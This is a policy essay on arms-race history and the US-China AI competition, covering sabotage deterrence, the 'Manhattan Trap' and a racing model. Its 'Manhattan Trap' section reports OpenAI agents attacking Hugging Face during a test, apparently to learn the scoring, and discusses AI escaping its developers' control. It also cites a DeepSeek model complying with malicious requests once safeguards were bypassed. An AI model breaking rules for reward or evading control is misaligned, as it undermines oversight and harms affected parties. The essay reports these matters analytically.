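Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 convinced that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States. The Soviets had built many missiles and had invaded Afghanistan in 1979. But in 1983 the CIA concluded that it had overstated the growth of Soviet military spending, which had slowed to about 2 per cent a year after 1976, and that weapons purchases had hardly increased. By then the American military budget was growing rapidly, and it rose by about half after inflation between 1980 and 1985. In March 1983 Reagan also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield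 against missiles.

Moscow at first reacted with alarm. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, had its officers abroad look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in ministries. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet air units went on alert. Historians dispute how serious the alarm was. Using Warsaw Pact records, Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders never expected an attack. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States.

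The Soviet Union later made concessions that few people in 1983 had thought possible. In the treaty of December 1987 on intermediate-range missiles, it agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. It then withdrew from Afghanistan and gave up control of its allies in Eastern Europe.

On one reading, American pressure forced these concessions. The Soviet economy was much smaller than America's and spent a far larger share of its output on the military, perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984, warned that precise conventional weapons guided by advanced electronics were becoming nearly as destructive as small nuclear ones, and that the Soviet Union was falling behind in making them. In October 1986, before his summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee,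 that the country would lose a new round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its strength. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev recorded this at the time, so it is unusually good evidence that a technological and economic lead influenced a rival's decisions. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who made the most careful case for this reading in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), put more weight on the long decline of the Soviet economy than on Reagan's weapons.

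Other scholars give Gorbachev most of the credit. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union before him, faced the same American build-up and conceded almost nothing. Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet system and came to believe that the West would not attack his country. Vladislav Zubok, who used Soviet archives for *A Failed Empire* (2007), argues that Gorbachev's ideas and character were essential to what followed. Matthew Evangelista found in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists in contact with Western colleagues had helped persuade Gorbachev that restraint was safe.

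SDI may even have delayed an agreement. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if SDI was limited. Reagan refused, and the talks failed. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles. By then some of his scientific advisers were telling him that cheap countermeasures could defeat any shield, so his concession came after SDI had come to seem less threatening.

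Economic weakness probably explains why some Soviet leader had to change course, and Gorbachev's aims explain why the change took the form of concessions. A poorer country can sustain heavy military spending for decades if its rulers are willing to let the population go without, as North Korea's have been. Reagan's diplomacy also mattered. In his second term, he met Gorbachev five times and stopped calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. The United States was much safer in 1989 than in 1980, but it might have missed the opportunity Gorbachev presented if it had never moved from pressure to reassurance.

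### Do arms races lead to war?

Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and writers tend to choose cases that suit them. The political scientist Michael Wallace tried to avoid these problems in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) by measuring how fast both sides' military spending had grown before each of 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came with an arms race (82 per cent) and in three of the other 71 (4 per cent).

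Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of his 26 wars. In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), Paul Diehl combined such pairs and used a simpler test, counting a build-up as an arms race only if both countries raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a build-up became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up before them.

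Susan Sample compared the two methods in studies between 1997 and 2002. She found that mutual build-ups made great-power disputes more likely to become wars, although the effect was much smaller than Wallace's figures suggest. Several of the pairs whose disputes had ended peacefully were also at war within five years. But the link between build-ups and war held only before 1945. Sample suggested that nuclear weapons had made great powers more careful about letting disputes become wars.

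All these studies began with disputes, so they could not detect an arms race that had deterred one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, started instead with pairs of rival states, whether or not a dispute had broken out. It found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than rivals that were not, which counts against the idea that arms races usually keep the peace.

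Even so, the correlation does not show that arming causes war, because states arm when they expect war. In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs of countries, 100 pairs are bitterly hostile and have a 50 per cent chance of war, and 80 of them have an arms race. The other 100 pairs have a 5 per cent chance of war, and only ten have an arms race. If arming has no effect on whether they fight, war will still follow about 45 per cent of the arms races (40.5 of 90) and only 13 per cent of the other cases (14.5 of 110). If arming reduced the risk for hostile pairs that armed from 50 to 40 per cent, war would still follow 36 per cent of the arms races, and a researcher looking only at the totals would conclude that arming was dangerous.

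Gibler, Rider and Hutchison reduced this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals. They could not remove it, because some rivals are more hostile than others and nobody can measure how likely a government privately thinks war is. The statistics make it hard to believe that arms races are generally safe, but a government cannot use them to determine whether arming against a particular opponent will prevent a war or provoke one.

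### When arming too late was the mistake

The 1930s are the best evidence for the danger of doing too little. Until 1932 Britain planned its forces on the assumption that it would not fight a major war for ten years. Hitler came to power in January 1933 and soon began to rearm on a huge scale. By 1936 Germany was spending several times as much on its forces as Britain. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia, Britain had about two divisions ready to send to the Continent and had barely begun to receive Spitfire fighters. This weakness was one reason Britain agreed to let Germany take the Czech border regions. Germany then occupied the rest of the Czech lands and captured hundreds of tanks that it used against France in 1940.

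Lack of weapons was only part of the failure. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France was strong enough to drive them out but chose not to. British leaders also overestimated what German bombers could do, which helped to produce the surrender of 1938. Officials had predicted up to 600,000 deaths from bombing in the first 60 days of a war, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. In 1961, by contrast, exaggerating a rival's strength led to unnecessary missiles.

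Arming late also risked prompting an early attack. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Hitler chose war in 1939 partly because Britain, France and the United States had begun to rearm and Germany's advantage would only shrink. Moltke reasoned similarly in 1914. But Hitler wanted conquest in any case, so the democracies could not have prevented war by staying weak. They would have done better to rearm earlier, before Germany gained its advantage.

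Britain survived in 1940 because its defences were sufficient. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, had argued against trying to match Germany's bomber force. He wanted more fighters, which were cheaper and could stop Germany from winning quickly. Britain also built a chain of radar stations along its coast. The German air force had more aircraft in the summer of 1940, but it could not defeat the fighters and radar together. Good technology was essential to this result, even though Britain was not ahead overall.

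South Korea in 1950 is a similar case on a smaller scale. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops the year before and refused to give the South Korean army tanks, partly because it feared that South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, would use them to invade the North. North Korea attacked that June with well over a hundred Soviet tanks, and the South had almost nothing that could stop them. American officials knew that weapons can provoke a war but misjudged which Korean government was about to start one. A few hundred good anti-tank guns would have defended the South without making an invasion of the North much easier.

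## Whether the US-China AI competition fits the model

Washington needs to know why China is building AI if it is to avoid misjudging China as it misjudged the two Koreas in 1950. Step 1 of the argument assumes that China will press on whatever the United States does, while critics think American policy partly drives China's effort. China would probably be building military AI in any case, but there is little sign so far of an all-out Chinese effort to reach superintelligence first, and American actions could help to start one.

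### Whether it is an arms race

Paul Scharre wants the United States to lead in AI, but he rejects the phrase "AI arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he points out that an arms race involves unusually fast growth in military forces, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology like the computer, and most of its uses don't involve weapons. He also notes that military spending on AI was small, citing an estimate of about $5 billion for American defence research on AI in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

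The sums have grown since then. For the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but even this was little more than 1 per cent of a defence request of about $1 trillion. Total military spending did not pass Diehl's test for an arms race either, which requires both countries to raise their budgets by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, and America's grew more slowly on average. (Many foreign analysts believe that China spends more than it admits.)

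Scharre still saw two dangers in the competition, neither of which requires large budgets. He worried that militaries that believe they are in a race will skimp on testing, and that automated systems will speed up fighting until commanders lose control of it.

American officials describe AI competition as a race they want to win. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets the goal of "global dominance" and compares the contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson object that the space race ended when astronauts put a flag on the Moon, and that AI has no equivalent endpoint. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. American officials have not said they intend any of this, but Chinese officials who read that the United States seeks dominance have to consider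 what achieving it would take.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Arbel and Tokson call the idea of an AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. American leaders who think they are in a race invest more, which sets off the spiral that Jervis described.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). He writes, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Some of those promoting the story probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat, as groups with inside information and a stake in military spending have done before.

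China has reacted to the United States. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese strategists had closely followed the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, a 2014 plan to keep America's military edge through robotics, autonomy and other new technologies, and feared that their forces would fall a generation behind. But they were responding to American programmes and capabilities as well as to words. Beijing would probably not relax much if American politicians stopped talking about a race while American companies kept building larger data centres.

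What people say about AI capabilities matters more when they explain what the capabilities are for. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" and argue that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Xi Jinping has told Communist Party officials to study its collapse as a warning. Amodei's hope is therefore close to the outcome Chinese leaders most want to prevent.

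### What China wants

China could be pursuing at least three goals: a stronger army, a leading AI industry, and superintelligence before anyone else. Writers on both sides often treat evidence for one goal as evidence for another.

China says openly that it wants a stronger military and a leading AI industry. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi told the party congress that China would speed up its development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In 2024 the government also set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), the third in a series that began in 2014, and in 2025 it added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI.

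Anthropic takes China's military and domestic uses of AI as proof of hostile purposes. It says that Chinese strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American military, and that the army is buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also says that the security services in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to control the region's ethnic minorities. These are good reasons to fear what the Chinese government would do with better AI. But a government can repress its own people and modernise its army without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

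Rendall and colleagues find little evidence that China is trying to do that. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. Its main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, focuses on adoption. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chinese companies have also given away many of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought those models were about to decide the balance of power.

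Some Chinese executives do have larger ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a beginning and the final aim was superintelligence. Anthropic also observes that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. These companies answer to the Communist Party, so if Beijing later decided to pursue AGI, it would already have the people it needed.

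Public statements are weak evidence, because a government with a secret project would say the same things as one without. Its use of scarce chips is harder to fake. Beijing could pool its companies' computing power in a single project, as the AI Futures Project suggested, but has shown no sign of doing so. In the summer of 2025, when Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. A government in a desperate hurry would have taken the chips, while one that expected a long contest might prefer to give its own chipmakers the business. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about Washington. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has allowed Nvidia to ship the more powerful H200 under certain conditions, which is odd if it thinks it is in a short race.

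In the terms of the security dilemma, China seems to be both frightened and greedy. It would want Taiwan even if it felt entirely safe from American AI. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had ordered the army to be ready to invade by 2027. Taiwan would therefore still need defending if the United States showed restraint in AI. But restraint could affect whether Chinese leaders come to see superintelligence as a matter of survival. Step 1 is therefore plausible for drones, targeting and cyber operations, but unproven for superintelligence, the technology that Aschenbrenner and Amodei care about most.

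### How Beijing reads the export controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the United States imposed its first broad export controls on AI chips. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and the following March Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression".

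Some of this is propaganda, but the Chinese reading isn't far-fetched. A lead "as large as possible" has no upper limit, so China can satisfy the policy only by staying behind. American officials said they were targeting military uses, not China's economy as a whole, but the same chips serve both.

Chinese officials also say the controls do not work and only make the country more self-reliant. Anthropic suspects they say this to influence American policy, because company executives say the opposite. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Both accounts can be true, since the controls can hold companies back for several years and also convince the state that it must never depend on American suppliers again.

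American restrictions have already made it harder for the US and China to cooperate on AI. When the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation used part of the meeting to protest against the restrictions. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China who works on AI governance, said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the worsening relationship was damaging efforts to manage the risks of AI just as the science was advancing.

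In ChinAI, Ding thinks tighter chip controls would make Beijing less likely to accept verification built into the chips themselves, which is one way to check an agreement on AI. Events in July 2025 support him. American legislators had proposed that exported chips should report their location, to prevent smuggling. China's internet regulator suspected that such a feature could be used for surveillance, and it summoned Nvidia to explain supposed "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any.

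Yet in November 2024, while the controls were in force, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required no inspections, and neither side had to give up anything it wanted to keep, so it shows only that modest agreements are possible despite a good deal of distrust.

The Cold War gives mixed support to Anthropic's belief that talks go best when the United States is well ahead. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests came while the United States was well ahead, but the first limits on strategic missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. A government that is behind may want an agreement that slows its rival, but it may also refuse one that would make its inferiority permanent. Beijing could think a proposal would do this if it came from a country that wants the largest possible lead.

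### What makes AI harder to manage than missiles

In 1961, satellite photographs showed American officials that the missile gap did not exist. Satellites can also find data centres, but they cannot show what the models inside can do. Rendall and colleagues note that even the developers' own tests are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each might go to war expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks add to this risk, because a country may enter a crisis without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems.

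AI's civilian and military uses also overlap. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the army. Nuclear weapons meet both conditions fairly well, but AI meets neither, which puts it in what they call a "dead zone". To check that a country was not using AI for forbidden purposes, inspectors would need access to many of its military and commercial secrets, and the country might prefer an arms race to letting them in.

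AI also raises the fear of a sudden jump in a rival's capabilities, which other weapons seldom did. Britain could count German dreadnoughts during the two or three years they took to build. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a government might have only weeks to respond after learning that its rival was pulling ahead.

Experts disagree about whether getting through this period faster would help. Sarah Kreps, in one of the collection's chapters, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster, more open race could reduce that danger by giving everyone the same information. In another chapter, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, answers that speed is itself the danger, because fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Openness would probably help, but a race gives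 both sides strong reasons for secrecy, so the speed and openness Kreps hopes for may be incompatible.

### Attacking a rival's project before it succeeds

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may decide to strike first, as Moltke urged in 1914. Eric Schmidt, the technology executive Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, think this threat could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and quietly corrupting its training runs, then move to cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying. To limit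 escalation, they recommend that governments make clear what they would do at each stage and keep large data centres away from cities.

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger appears, on the basis of a guess. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the researcher Oscar Delaney doubt that a government could tell how close its rival was, or that sabotage would delay a determined developer for long. The developer could copy its models to other sites, repair the damage and hide its next attempt more carefully. A government that understood this might strike early, while a strike could still work, and so attack a project that was not a bid for dominance. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that small acts of sabotage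 are easy to deny, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation.

A simplified calculation shows when China would be tempted to attack an American AI project. It assumes that China fears American domination and a major war equally. China thinks the project has a 10 per cent chance of bringing domination, and that an attack would halve this chance but carry a 10 per cent risk of a major war. Attacking would lower the risk of domination by five percentage points and raise the risk of war by ten, so China holds back. If signs of a sudden jump in AI capabilities raised the estimated chance of domination to 50 per cent, the same attack would lower that risk by 25 points for the same ten-point increase in the risk of war, and China would be tempted to strike.

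Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, so he would deny that the estimate should rise so high. He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful fighter usually wins. He thinks a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its warheads keep it safe from a US invasion. Russia has developed an alternative to missiles, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

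If Fearon is right, neither side has a good reason to attack the other's data centres. But Mueller emphasises that leaders act on what they believe, so they could attack if they wrongly believed a rival was about to disarm them. The remedies he considers include protecting AI facilities, reassuring the rival and threatening to retaliate.

Rendall and colleagues think that disbelief in superintelligence offers some protection for now. Leaders who regard it as science fiction are unlikely to risk nuclear war over it, but they are also unlikely to take precautions against losing control of it. If they became convinced that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly, they might take the kind of risk Kennedy took over Cuba. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing already claims the island.

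### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and use them to argue against the race. They describe three obstacles that the United States would have to overcome before it could benefit from winning.

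The United States would first have to avoid a war with China. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, an informed Chinese government has a strong reason to attack the American project before it is complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal the models, the United States loses its lead, and if China cannot, it has more reason to attack.

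The next obstacle is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop it. If an AI able to defeat every army escaped control, it could defeat the army of the country that built it. To gain such an advantage before anyone could respond, the AI would have to improve extremely fast, and methods that controlled it one month might not work the next.

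The last obstacle is concentrated power. Whoever controlled a superintelligent system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

Current AI gives some reason to worry about control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, the signal that developers use to train them. The agents were not superintelligent, however, and people stopped them.

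A race makes such failures more likely. It leaves less time for research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. It also moves money and people away from that research, discourages laboratories from sharing what they learn, and gives the least careful developer the most influence. If six laboratories could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead recklessly, the chance that at least one would do so is about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). Some officials have openly accepted this kind of risk. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He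 said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

These dangers are why Katzke and Futerman think that informed governments should prefer mutual restraint. How far this convinces depends on their premises.

Fearon rejects the premise of decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing at the limits of a superintelligence may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. If Fearon is right, the trap disappears, but so does much of the reason to race, since a country that came second could still defend itself. The trap argument is also weak against more modest policies. A lead can be useful without being big enough to provoke a war, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can preserve a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore most damaging to Aschenbrenner and to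 the congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It damages Anthropic's proposal only if Anthropic is right that a lead in compute will compound, because then a lead of 12 to 24 months could become decisive.

The model assumes that governments are well informed, but China may not yet take superintelligence seriously. It may do so in three years. An American government could use that time to get far ahead, but rapid American progress would be the thing most likely to change the Chinese government's mind, as Aschenbrenner himself expects.

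Even informed governments may disagree about the danger. If mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, a safe victory 15 and any failure nothing, then racing against a restrained rival makes sense when the chance of getting past all three obstacles is above two-thirds. A government that gives itself a 90 per cent chance of getting past each obstacle, independently of the others, would put the total at 73 per cent and race, while one that estimates 80 per cent for each would get 51 per cent and hold back. One optimistic government would be enough to start the race, and confident people tend to rise in both governments and AI companies.

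Katzke and Futerman also treat each country as a single player. But in the United States, private companies decide how fast to build, and they compete with one another as well as with China. In 2024, Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI, which would have made an agreement easier to verify. That now looks doubtful, because the same companies use their largest data centres both to serve customers and to develop the next generation of models.

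### Whether a lead makes caution affordable

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release products without enough testing, and would make governments afraid to regulate them. Ding doubts that a large American lead would be safer. He cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in support.

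In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

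When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on the gap between the best team and the next one, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it about an *s* − Δ chance of winning safely. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will try to overtake when *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently when *s* is larger than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore cannot raise its safety above Δ/*e* without drawing its rival into the race.

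With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.6, which is better for that team than the 0.4 it could expect from letting the leader win (0.8 × 0.5).

| | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
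| Larger lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Larger lead, twice the enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Same lead, half the enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

The second row supports Anthropic, since a larger lead lets the leader be more careful if nothing else changes. The third row shows that the policy could fail if the United States lengthened its lead with measures that made China more hostile. The added hostility could cancel the benefit and leave everyone in greater danger. Politicians who describe defeat as slavery are raising *e*. Vice President Vance, for example, has warned that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if they paused for safety.

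The passage that Ding quotes concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and it applies when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, because strong ones expect to win anyway. With enmity at 0.5 and capability counting for little, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent with two teams and 72 per cent with five. If capability counts for five times as much, the chance falls to 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Ding is right that a lead can raise or lower the risk, but the role of enmity is better evidence for this. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

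The model leaves out a lot by treating safety purely as a delay, fixing each team's capability in advance, and assuming that every team knows how dangerous its own choices are. It also assumes that all teams are equally cautious by nature, which Anthropic would dispute. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluations in 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures concern misuse more than loss of control, but they are a reason to care who comes first. They give less support to a policy that frightens the less careful side into hurrying.

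Everything in the model also depends on the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. Anthropic measures America's lead over China, but the leading American laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American laboratory. If China fell two years behind, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be months apart, and each would still have to decide how much testing it could do without falling behind the others.

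## What the pursuit of superiority does to democracy at home

If the law made every American laboratory run the same safety tests, none would fall behind the others by running them. But politicians and companies now cite the race with China to argue against such laws. This matters for step 4, which assumes that a democracy with a technological lead will use its power for democratic values. It might not if competition leads to the removal of legal limits, if a handful of people gain control of the technology, or if the government uses the technology against the rights it is meant to protect.

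### The race as an argument against rules

The law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". A government would give up safety rules to move faster, get ahead, and then write better rules from a position of strength. Abiri does not dispute that there is a race, but he asks whether dropping rules would help a country win it. He argues that the plan makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers down a great deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer.

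He thinks all three assumptions are false. He disputes that a lead would last, citing figures in which the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Such percentages understate the American lead, but even a lead of seven or eight months is short compared with the years it can take to rebuild an abandoned system of regulation.

Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up investment, because companies know what they will be liable for. Most of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. AI may be different, since a three-month delay does more harm in an industry where products go out of date within a year. He also argues that weak oversight makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, could help people make biological weapons later, and might eventually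 leave nobody in control of the most powerful systems. American rules would not stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, but they would cover today's most capable models.

Advocates of speed reply that a country that loses the race may never get the chance to regulate. In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, so the United States cannot wait for proper legislation. Whether this is right depends on how much delay rules cause. If a company keeps developing its next model while it tests the current one, a rule that delays each release by a month shortens a seven-month lead to six months.

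Politicians and companies have used the argument widely. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Abiri also found the argument in Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing. The notes said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

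The changes in American rules have been more modest than the rhetoric.

| Rule or proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| President Biden's 2023 order, which told developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws | The House passed it in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| State AI laws | In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but his order could not repeal them |
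| Independent testing of American weapons | In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the responsible office's staff by about half, mainly to save money |
| Limits that companies put on military use of their AI | In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that contracts must allow "any lawful use" |

China has loosened some of its rules too. Its 2023 draft regulations for generative AI would have required companies to get approval before offering a service. The final version dropped that general requirement but kept security assessments and political censorship. Each government can now cite the other's looser rules to justify loosening its own.

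The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has embraced speed most openly. Its AI strategy of January 2026 describes adopting AI as "a race", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of War (2026) wanted its leading AI projects to show users a first version within six months. The strategy also contains Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts a system, not how well it works. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth, in a speech about the strategy, listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that "we are blowing up".

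Slow procurement can cost soldiers' lives, so Hegseth has a point about delay. But a commander who receives an untested system may learn only in battle whether it works. The administration has kept some standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that a presidential memo requires national security AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. The memo also brings testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration had relied on a civilian agency, so the departments that want to use a system have more say over whether it is good enough.

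### Who gains from the argument

Abiri thinks the case against regulation persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. A lot of money is at stake. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of software and services from Palantir over ten years. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its new shareholders stand to gain if governments hold back its Chinese competitors.

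Outsiders can check some of these companies' claims. Anthropic's estimate that American models are at least several months ahead is consistent with the eight-month lead estimated separately by CAISI, a government body that sells no models. But nobody outside Palantir can yet test its prediction that AI-based deterrence will replace nuclear deterrence.

A company's interests can also conflict. Anthropic wants a larger American lead and sold its Claude models to the military, but it lost that business in 2026 because it refused to allow two uses of them. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars. A sceptic could answer that a reputation for principle attracts other customers. Whether the two limits were justified does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

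### Anthropic and the Pentagon

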